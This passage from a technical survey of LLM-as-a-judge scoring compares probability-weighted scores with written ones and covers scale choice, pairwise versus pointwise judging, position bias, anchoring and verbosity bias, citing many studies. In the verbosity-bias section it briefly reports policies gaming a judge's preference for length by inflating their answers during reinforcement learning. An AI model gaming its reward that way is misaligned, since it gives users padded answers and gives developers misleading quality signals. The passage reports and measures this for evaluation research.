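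Lee and colleagues use the same formula in direct RLAIF, where the judge's score is the reward. They take the likelihood of each score token from 1 to 10 and divide by the total, since some probability always goes to tokens that are not scores. They then compute

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

and rescale the result to lie between −1 and 1. With the straight-line rescaling $2(s-1)/9 - 1$, answer A gets a reward of 0.36 and answer B gets 0.42.

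An expected score can fall between the numbers a judge tends to write. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses GPT-4o to rate answers from 0 to 100, gives the example of a judge that puts 60% of its probability on 30 and 40% on 40, for an expected score of 34. But the expected score doesn't show how spread out the judge's scores are.

In G-Eval, weighting by probability raised the agreement between GPT-3.5's scores and human ratings of summaries. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, rose from 0.346 to 0.401. For GPT-4, with probabilities estimated from samples, it rose only from 0.502 to 0.514. Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, fell for GPT-4 from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the many ties among the written scores, which inflate tau.

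### Yes/no questions and stated confidence

A developer can also ask a question with two answers, such as "Is this answer correct?", and compare the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no":

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \sigma(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.66 and "no" has 0.22, the score is 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.22) = 0.75. A yes/no score is an expected score on a scale of only 0 and 1. It suits questions with a clear threshold, such as whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't measure how far above the threshold an answer is. A good essay and a brilliant one may both get 0.99 for "Is this essay well written?"

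A stated confidence is a probability that the judge writes out, such as "80%", when the prompt asks how likely an answer is to be right. It requires only the judge's text output from a single call. Like a written score, it can have problems with rounding and ties.

| Readout | Access needed | Cost per answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | Text | One call | Ties |
| Average of several numbers | Text | One output per sample | Sampling error |
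| Expected score | Probabilities of the score tokens | One call, one output token | Some providers hide the probabilities |
| Yes/no probability | Probabilities of two tokens | One call, one output token per question | Little detail far from the bar |
| Stated confidence | Text | One call | Rounding and ties |

Neither token probabilities nor stated probabilities are guaranteed to be calibrated. A token probability of 0.95 for "yes" means that the judge would write "yes" 95% of the time, and it could be wrong every time. Landesberg compared the two kinds of probability by having GPT-5 judge which of two answers was better. The average calibration error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 when the prompt asked GPT-5 to state the probability that answer A was better than answer B.

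Those averages don't show the direction of the error, but the token probabilities were probably overconfident. GPT-5's choices agreed with the reference scores 81% of the time, so probabilities near 1 would overstate its accuracy by almost 0.2. An error of 0.12 is still large for a number meant as a probability. The comparison also covers only one judge and one set of prompts.

Some developers use confidence to decide which answers to send to a more trusted grader. Landesberg found that a small gap between two scores was a weak sign that an answer should be sent. Disagreement between repeated judgments worked better, though uncertainty measures of this kind captured only 26% of the benefit of sending exactly the right answers.

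### How much the probabilities add

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the broadest comparison of these readouts in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o and three much smaller open models, including Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, and 1,132 MT-Bench comparisons on which all human raters agreed. Each judge scored answers from 1 to 9 and received one point for scoring the better answer higher and half a point for a tie.

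The researchers compared the mean of the judge's distribution, which is the expected score, with its mode, the likeliest score. They did this for pointwise scores, for scores given to two answers in one prompt, and for pairwise choices. They also ran every judge with and without a short written explanation before the score. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These are the results for pointwise scores on RewardBench, as percentages:

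| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mean, with explanation | Mode, no explanation | Mean, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Nearly all of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half correct, so the mean gains 22 points on 17% of the data, or 3.7 points overall, close to the actual gain of 4. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points, against an actual gain of 7.1. On pairs without ties, the two readouts were about equally accurate.

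Wang and colleagues also tried using the shape of the distribution. One method lowers each answer's expected score by an amount that grows with the spread below the mean, which penalises answers to which the judge assigns some probability of a much lower score. It raised GPT-4o only from 88.0% to 88.4% and Llama from 79.3% to 79.9%, so most of the benefit came from using the mean. On MT-Bench, human raters disagreed slightly more often where GPT-4o's pointwise scores were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.21 to 0.24.

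### Why reasoning narrows the distribution

Dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges when the score was the mean of the distribution, but by only 1.4 points when it was the mode. The explanation had narrowed the distribution. GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench had an average standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale with an explanation and about 0.8 without one.

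This happens because the judge settles on one line of argument before it reaches the score. Let $r$ stand for the written reasoning. The probability that a judge which reasons first ends up at score $s$ is an average over everything it might have written:

$$P(s \mid x, y) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, y)\, P(s \mid x, y, r)$$

Score probabilities read after the judge has written its reasoning reflect only the one explanation it happened to write. Suppose that in half of its possible explanations the judge criticizes an omission and gives a 6, and in the other half it praises the answer's clarity and gives an 8. The expected score over all explanations is 7. But after any single explanation, almost all the probability is on either 6 or 8, so the expected score is nearly the same as the written score and about a point away from 7.

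Averaging over several complete explanations would recover the lost spread, but the judge would have to write each one. Wang and colleagues did not test that. They also tried only one prompt for explanations in each setting, and asked for short ones, so their result doesn't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning. But explanations lowered accuracy even on RewardBench's mathematics and code questions, where Llama's expected scores were 81.9% accurate without an explanation and 70.2% with one.

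Reasoning did help with pairwise choices. Lee and colleagues found that asking PaLM 2 to reason first consistently brought its choices closer to people's. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the three small judges also chose better after writing an explanation. G-Eval gets some of the benefit without narrowing the distribution of scores. Its judge writes a list of evaluation steps once for the whole task. Every prompt then includes that list, and the judge gives each summary a score with no further text. Removing the steps lowered GPT-4's correlation with human ratings from 0.514 to 0.500.

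### Choosing a scale

A longer scale seems an obvious cure for ties, but it helps some readouts far more than others. Wang and colleagues repeated their pointwise test with scores from 1 to 99. Without explanations, accuracy on RewardBench changed as follows:

| Judge and readout | Scale of 1 to 9 | Scale of 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, likeliest score | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o, expected score | 88.0 | 86.7 |
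| Llama-3.1-8B, likeliest score | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, expected score | 79.3 | 79.3 |

GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on the longer scale, on 20% of pairs instead of 17%. The model spread its probability unevenly over the new options. In a run with explanations on MT-Bench, it gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to them only 0.002, an example of number bias. Landesberg similarly found that converting GPT-5's 0–100 scores to a 20-step scale changed almost nothing, because GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values.

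The longer scale did make written scores more accurate when the judge explained itself first. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.1% and Llama's from 69.6% to 73.4%. Developers who want an explanation and can't see token probabilities therefore have some reason to ask for scores out of 100. For those who use token probabilities, a scale of about ten points is no less accurate on this evidence. The study did not test five-point scales for pointwise scores.

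Short scales also make the probabilities easier to read. Some models split numbers into digits, so "10" becomes the token "1" followed by the token "0". On a 1–10 scale, the probability of "1" as the first token then covers both the lowest score and the highest. Suppose "1" has a probability of 0.30, and "0" follows it 90% of the time. Then the score 10 has a probability of 0.27, and the score 1 has 0.03. Treating the whole 0.30 as a score of 1 lowers the expected score by 2.4 points. Reading one more token separates the two scores, and a 1–9 scale avoids the problem. On a 0–100 scale, if the model splits every number, the probabilities would have to be read separately after each possible first digit.

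Access limits also matter more on long scales. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, which is enough for ten scores but not for 99. When GPT-4o gave scores on the 99-point scale without explanations, the score tokens that Wang and colleagues could see held only 88% to 90% of its probability on average.

The developer also has to find the token that contains the score. On models they ran themselves, Wang and colleagues wrote the start of the reply, such as "Rating A:", so that the next token had to be the score. With GPT-4o, they searched the reply for the score and gave the answer the lowest score if they couldn't find one. In training, a default like that would penalise the policy for the judge's formatting mistake.

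### Pointwise scores or pairwise choices: accuracy

*Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' pairwise choices were more stable and closer to human judgments than their absolute scores. Wang and colleagues found that this depended on the judge. The table gives each judge's accuracy with the mean readout, with or without an explanation, whichever was better:

| Judge | RewardBench, pointwise | RewardBench, pairwise | MT-Bench, pointwise | MT-Bench, pairwise |
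|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 74.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2 | 69.7 | 81.6 | 75.4 |

GPT-4o did better with pairs, and the three small models did better with single answers. The researchers suggest that seeing a second answer helps only fairly capable judges. Without explanations, GPT-4o's advantage with pairs on RewardBench was 5.7 points using the most likely option and 2.5 points using the mean. More than half of the apparent benefit of comparison therefore came from taking the most likely pointwise score instead of the mean.

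That matters for Landesberg's comparison, which gives the strongest numbers in favour of pairwise judging but uses written pointwise scores. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's pointwise scores tied 60% of the time and its pairwise choices 4% of the time. With ties counted as half, accuracy was 60.5% for scores and 80.6% for choices. Using the scores to pick the better of two answers achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random picking, compared with 61% for pairwise choices. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of the tied answers apart, because its pairwise choices were right 78.5% of the time when its scores tied but the reference scores did not.

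The advantage of pairwise judging with two answers did not carry over reliably to larger groups. When Landesberg compared every pair among four answers and accounted strictly for the tokens used, pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5. Pairwise judging had done better in a looser analysis of incomplete data.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives another example of a capable judge with poor pointwise scores. Two judges assessed descriptions of situations in a reinforcement-learning task, and both did better when they compared situations than when they scored them one at a time. The stronger judge ranked the situations more accurately than the weaker one but scored them less accurately, because it gave so many a 0 or a 9. Half of the pairs built from its scores were ties, compared with 2.7% of those built from its rankings.

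Very small judges may be unreliable whether they score answers or compare them. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models of at most 8 billion parameters on picking the best of four answers, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models averaged 17.3% with pointwise scores, 19.7% with pairwise choices and 21.0% when ranking all four answers in one prompt. No format was best for every model. Qwen3-8B, the best of the 13 at pointwise scoring, got 32.2% with scores and 24.8% with pairs.

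### Distraction, consistency and the number of calls

The main evidence for pointwise scores is that they are less easily swayed than pairwise choices by features that ought not to matter, such as an assertive tone. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its content. Pairwise choices switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases, while preferences derived from pointwise scores switched in only 9%. The pattern held for all four judges, which ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

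A second test used answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, which a program could verify, so the right verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, but pairwise judges chose a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt offered that option. When the researchers gave a more assertive tone to an answer that broke one or two instructions, pairwise accuracy dropped sharply but pointwise accuracy barely changed.

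Some of this robustness may come from coarse scores. Tripathi and colleagues computed probability-weighted scores, which would almost never be exactly equal, so the high tie rates suggest that the team rounded them. Rounding removes the small effect of an assertive tone, but it also removes small differences in quality. That would help to explain why pointwise scores look good in this study, where most ties were correct, and poor in Landesberg's, where the judge could detect a difference between most of the tied responses. Tripathi's study also covered only open models, judging without written reasoning.

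In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of pairwise verdicts went against the judge's own majority. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average pointwise scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

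Those figures compare an average of 50 scores with individual verdicts, so they don't show that a single pointwise score is more stable than a single choice. Yagubyan also picked pairs of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, and shuffled the order of the answers, so some of the flips reflect position bias. The experiment does show that a forced choice can look decisive when the judge has little basis for it.

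Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that such flips are mostly harmless. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge should be inconsistent about two nearly equal answers, and swapping them hardly changes the overall ranking. In a simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts, a judge's results on the usual consistency checks were only weakly related to how accurately it ranked the texts. This is reassuring for leaderboards, but less so for GRPO, because the answers in a group all come from one policy and may be close in quality.

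Pairwise choices can also form cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B and 7.6% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Pointwise scores can't form cycles, because numbers always have an order. If pairwise choices were always consistent, a developer could sort 64 answers in roughly 400 comparisons. Because cycles are possible, the safe course is to compare all 2,016 pairs, which takes 4,032 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

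Pairwise comparison can be done with fewer calls. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends comparing only a subset of pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. Another option is to compare each answer with one fixed reference answer, which takes no more calls than pointwise scoring. Huang, Cheng and colleagues used this comparison as a reward in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It produced better policies on average than having the same judge write a score from 1 to 10. But the reference answers came from GPT-4o, so the pairwise judge had an example of a good answer that the pointwise judge lacked.

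## Position bias: the order of answers, score options and criteria

Position bias occurs when a judge's verdict depends on where something appears in the prompt. In its familiar form, a judge comparing two answers favours whichever comes first, or whichever comes second. Position bias can also affect a judge that scores a single answer, because the prompt often lists possible scores or criteria, and the order of those lists can change the score.

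### The swap test

To test for position bias in pairwise comparisons, a developer runs the judge twice on the same two answers, reversing their order the second time. A judge that picks the same answer both times outputs "1" in one call and "2" in the other. If it outputs the same number both times, it has picked a different answer each time.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues ran this test on pairs of summaries, with three sizes of PaLM 2 as the judge:

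| Judge | Chose the same position both times | Position it usually chose in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 56% | Second (99%) |

They suggested that larger models are better at judging content and so rely less on position. Size is a less reliable guide to position bias among newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench with the answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4-mini, at 1.3 points, was less biased than GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off reasoning where models had it, so the figures may differ with reasoning on.

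Flips also tend to be more common when the answers are harder to judge. Across 16 of these judges, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where the task is to spot the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B was the most position-biased of the 21 judges, yet its verdicts were almost identical from run to run, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992.

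Some flips are just chance. Suppose a judge prefers answer A but picks it in any one call only with probability $p$. Its two verdicts then disagree with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

Now suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$. It flips with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 \ge 0.5$$

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses the flip rate to distinguish position bias from chance, because chance alone can't push the rate above 50%. Its four open-weight judges flipped on 55.4% of pairs overall. Gemma 2 flipped on 78.8%, the rate expected from a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time.

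Below 50%, the flip rate alone can't separate chance from a mild position bias, but the direction of the flips can help. By chance, a judge would choose the first position both times about as often as the second. PaLM 2 L flipped on only 18% of pairs, but 94% of those flips favoured the first position, so chance can't explain most of them. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports an even more lopsided split for Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries. Of 908 cases where the order affected its verdict, it chose the second position both times in 794 and the first position both times in one. Norman and colleagues found a gap of only 4.1 points for the same model on MT-Bench, so a bias measured on one task and prompt may not be the same on another.

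### Averaging over both orders

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results. Lee and colleagues did this with the judge's probabilities for each pair, and Agnihotri and Kapoor build the same step into their calibrated reward. To see what averaging does, let $d$ be the gap in raw value between answers A and B that comes from their content, and let $b$ be a bonus for standing first. The averaged probability for A is

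$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the judge gives A a probability of 0.82 when A comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. The average is 0.60, close to the 0.62 that an unbiased judge would give. With $b = 3$, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.08, and the average is 0.52. The better answer stays ahead, but the strong position bias pulls the soft label much too close to 0.5. If the bonus is constant, averaging the raw-value gaps before converting them to a probability avoids this, because 0.5 + 3 and 0.5 − 3 average to 0.5.

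If the judge returns only a choice, two conflicting verdicts become a tie, and any real preference the judge had on that pair is lost. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts became ties. Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favour answers from models in their own family. The advantage was 6.7 percentage points when flipped pairs counted as ties, and 21.1 points on the pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the swap. They warn that the second figure comes from a selected subset and isn't a corrected estimate, but it shows how much counting flipped pairs as ties could understate the advantage.

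That family preference also illustrates a limit of averaging over both orders, which removes only the bias that depends on an answer's position. A judge that favours long answers, or answers from its own model family, favours them in either order. Averaging also doubles the number of calls. Asking once with the order chosen at random avoids the extra calls and prevents position bias from consistently favouring one source of answers, but leaves the bias in the individual labels as noise.

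### Training a judge to ignore the order

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked position bias while they trained a judge to compare two pieces of creative writing. The judge received both pieces in one prompt and scored each from 0 to 10. As training examples, the researchers collected judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first piece the higher score about 60% of the time. To keep this bias out of the training data, they used a pair only if Claude's scores matched the known preference in both orders, and they included it in both orders. This left 500 of the 1,000 pairs.

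Although these examples were balanced, the Qwen3-32B judge they fine-tuned on them had a position bias, favouring the second piece instead.

The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded the judge for giving the preferred piece the higher score. The preferred piece came first in half the examples, so favouring either position lowered the judge's reward. The share of verdicts for the first piece moved towards 50%, though it still swung from batch to batch. The researchers then gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position was winning too often, and the swings became visibly smaller. For example, if the first piece won 60% of the comparisons in a batch, correct verdicts for first pieces had a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for second pieces had a weight of 1.2.

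A judge can choose each position equally often over a batch and still change its verdict on a pair when the answers are swapped, because a lean towards the first position on some pairs can offset a lean towards the second on others. Other training methods address position bias within each pair. *J4R* (2025) puts both orders of a pair into the same GRPO group. *MJ1* (2026), which trains a judge of images and text, adds a reward for consistency across the two orders.

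### Position bias with a single answer

Position bias can also affect pointwise scoring, where the judge sees only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this happens because a rubric turns scoring into a multiple-choice question. A five-point rubric usually lists "Score 1" with a description, then "Score 2", and so on, and the judge picks the description that fits best. The judge may favour an option because of its place in the list.

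Simply counting how often the judge picks each place won't show this. If the judge often picks the last option, it may favour the last place, or it may be reading good answers, since 5 normally comes last. Xu and colleagues separated the two explanations by having the judge score every answer under ten versions of the rubric:

| Rotations of the ascending list | Rotations of the descending list |
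|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

Each score appears in each position exactly twice, so a judge that gives an answer the same score every time will pick each position twice, or 20% of the time. A consistent departure from 20% must therefore come from position, however good or bad the answers are.

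The researchers tested six open-weight judges on stories, summaries and chatbot answers. These are the percentages for the two sets that also had human ratings:

| Judge | Stories: first option | Stories: last option | Summaries: first option | Summaries: last option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
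| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 24.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.9 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 31.4 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option, and Gemma-3-27B favoured the last more strongly. GPT-OSS-120B showed little preference. On an ordinary 1-to-5 rubric, these biases would lower GPT-OSS-20B's scores and raise Gemma-3-27B's, so a developer could mistake them for harshness and leniency.

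For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest on scales with three or five options. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the rubric went from five options to nine. This weakens the case for scales of about ten points, at least when the prompt describes every point.

Rewording the prompt did little to reduce the bias. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced it by 1%, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made the bias 21% stronger. The most effective prompt change was adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, which weakened the bias by about a third.

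### The order of the criteria

A prompt can also ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance, each from 1 to 5. To test the effect of their order, Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria and left out the list of described score options. Position affected the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between the positions where a criterion scored highest and lowest averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. When the same judge rated stories, its engagement scores were 0.52 points above their average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth.

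The effects of criterion order are separate from those of score-option order, so correcting one leaves the other in place. Criterion order may matter because the judge writes its scores in sequence, so earlier scores can influence later ones. Scoring each criterion in a separate call would remove the ordering but require more calls.

### When reordering helps, and how many orders it takes

Averaging over the ten rubric orders balances out a judge's preference for certain positions, but doesn't guarantee better scores. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of using ten calls per answer: the ten balanced orders, ten random orders, and the standard order repeated ten times. They tested six judges against two sets of human ratings. The balanced orders agreed with the human ratings significantly better than the repeated standard order in 8 of the 12 comparisons, with correlations higher by 0.018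 to 0.083. In the other four, the difference was not significant.

The researchers conclude that reordering helps mainly when the judge is strongly biased. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-3-27B improved on both sets, but part of the gain probably comes from averaging varied scores rather than from cancelling bias. The judges ran at temperature 0, where they nearly always choose the most likely token, so repeating one prompt ten times produced almost the same score each time. Ten different orders produce a spread of scores, and their average can separate answers that would otherwise tie. Averaging can help even when the bias remains: at higher temperatures, Qwen3.5-9B's correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31 although its position bias didn't fall. An expected score computed from the token probabilities might capture some of the same benefit in a single call, but it would still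 contain the position bias.

Random orders did as well as balanced ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons and differed by at most 0.015 in the other two. Averaging over three orders gave about 70% of the improvement from ten, and averaging over five gave about 87%. A developer can therefore shuffle the options three to five times and average the scores, without balancing the orders exactly.

The winning answer can change on many prompts even when overall correlation changes little. For prompts with four candidate answers, Xu and colleagues compared the top-scored answer under the standard order with the one under the balanced orders. The two differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for any position, they differed on 21% to 38%. Some of these changes probably broke ties rather than reversed a ranking,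 because the standard order gives nearly whole-number scores and an average of ten orders doesn't.

For training, the changed winners matter more than the change in average score. They suggest that rubric order affects some answers more than others, so the effect would not cancel in GRPO. Position may matter most when the judge could easily choose either of two descriptions. If the developer shuffles the rubric, it makes sense to use the same few orders for every answer in a group. Otherwise one answer could outscore another because it was judged with a more favourable order. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy on either set of scores, so the effect on training is still unmeasured.

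### Reversed rubrics, new labels and sample answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed several parts of the scoring prompt while keeping the answer the same. Their baseline was a rubric running from 1 to 5. They reversed it, shuffled it, or relabelled the scores as letters (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). In another version, they added a sample answer marked as deserving a 5. The flip rate here is the percentage of answers whose score changed. These are the results for 2,780 answers from BiGGen Bench, a test set with human ratings:

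| Judge | Reversed | Shuffled | Letters | Roman numerals | Sample answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

Most changes were small. When reversing the rubric changed GPT-4o's score, the score moved by 1.2 points on average. New labels don't change the order, so the score changes they produce must come from something other than position, possibly number bias.

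A score that changes when the rubric is reversed is not necessarily less accurate. Reversing the rubric changed almost half of Qwen3-8B's scores, yet their correlation with human ratings rose slightly on BiGGen Bench, from 0.509 to 0.522. On FLASK, the other human-rated set, it fell from 0.504 to 0.489. GPT-4o's correlation rose on both sets, from 0.567 to 0.584 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.553 to 0.575 on FLASK, so there is no reason to assume that the conventional ascending order is the right one.

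Li and colleagues recommend trying a descending rubric or letter grades, and avoiding shuffled rubrics because they tend to lower accuracy. The gains are small and vary with the judge and the dataset, so a developer would need some human ratings to choose a format. The advice against shuffling seems to conflict with the results of Xu and colleagues, but Li and colleagues took one score from a shuffled rubric, while Xu and colleagues averaged several, which lets the effects of different orders partly cancel.

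The sample answer had the largest effect on four of the five judges, and the changes were mostly improvements. Across the two human-rated sets, adding a sample answer worth 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores and gave some of the highest correlations with human ratings. The sample shows the judge what a top answer looks like, so a high flip rate in this case doesn't indicate bias. Sample answers marked 1 to 4 were riskier, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the answer being judged a score close to the sample's.

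### Showing the judge an earlier score

A number in the prompt can pull scores even when no sample answer comes with it. This matters in systems that score a draft, have a model revise it and score it again, because the old score may still be in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect with eight judges and 20 fixed texts, scored from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, chosen at random from below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

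Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the earlier score. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points, and GPT-4.1's fell by 14.

The size of the earlier score seemed to matter less than its presence. On one creative-writing text, the added lines reduced the probability GPT-4.1 gave the digit 5 from 0.93 to almost zero and raised the probability of the digit 4 from 0.07 to nearly 1. With the lines added, these probabilities hardly changed as the earlier score went from 1.0 to 3.9. Because the lines changed the probabilities themselves, an expected score would have fallen too.

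Instructions did not reliably help. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, by 0.46 with a warning to disregard the earlier score and by 0.63 when the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis. The warning worked better in a classification task, where GPT-4.1 checked marketing messages for compliance. On 219 messages, showing it a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. With the warning, accuracy was 74% whether or not it saw the label.

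The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the earlier score, since the attempt number appeared alongside it. The judges also had no information showing that the earlier score was random, and in real use a low score from a previous round might be useful evidence. But a judge that takes it into account no longer scores the text independently. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving earlier scores out of the prompt when the aim is independent scoring.

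## Verbosity bias: the pull of longer answers

Verbosity bias is a tendency to favor longer answers more than their quality justifies. Because the error depends on the answer, a policy can exploit it by writing more. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training for chat quality doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

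A correlation between length and score doesn't establish verbosity bias, because longer answers are often better. Suppose a prompt asks for the causes of the First World War, and answers of 50, 100 and 150 words name one, two and three causes. A judge that counts only correct causes might score them 3, 6 and 9. Its scores would correlate perfectly with length even though it has no verbosity bias. A fairer test pads the 50-word answer to 150 words without adding a cause. If the score rises from 3 to 5, the judge is rewarding length.

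*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) concludes that longer answers are more likely to win mainly because they contain more information. To measure verbosity bias, researchers therefore have to hold answer quality fixed or compare the judge with someone who can assess that quality.

### Comparing the judge with people

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*. They generated 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts and had GPT-4 compare pairs in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The researchers pointed out that this didn't prove a bias, since the longer answers might have been better.

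They then compared GPT-4's choices with human choices between pairs of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. The difference is their measure of verbosity bias:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose the longer})$$

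Verbosity bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses an equivalent formula, the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right.

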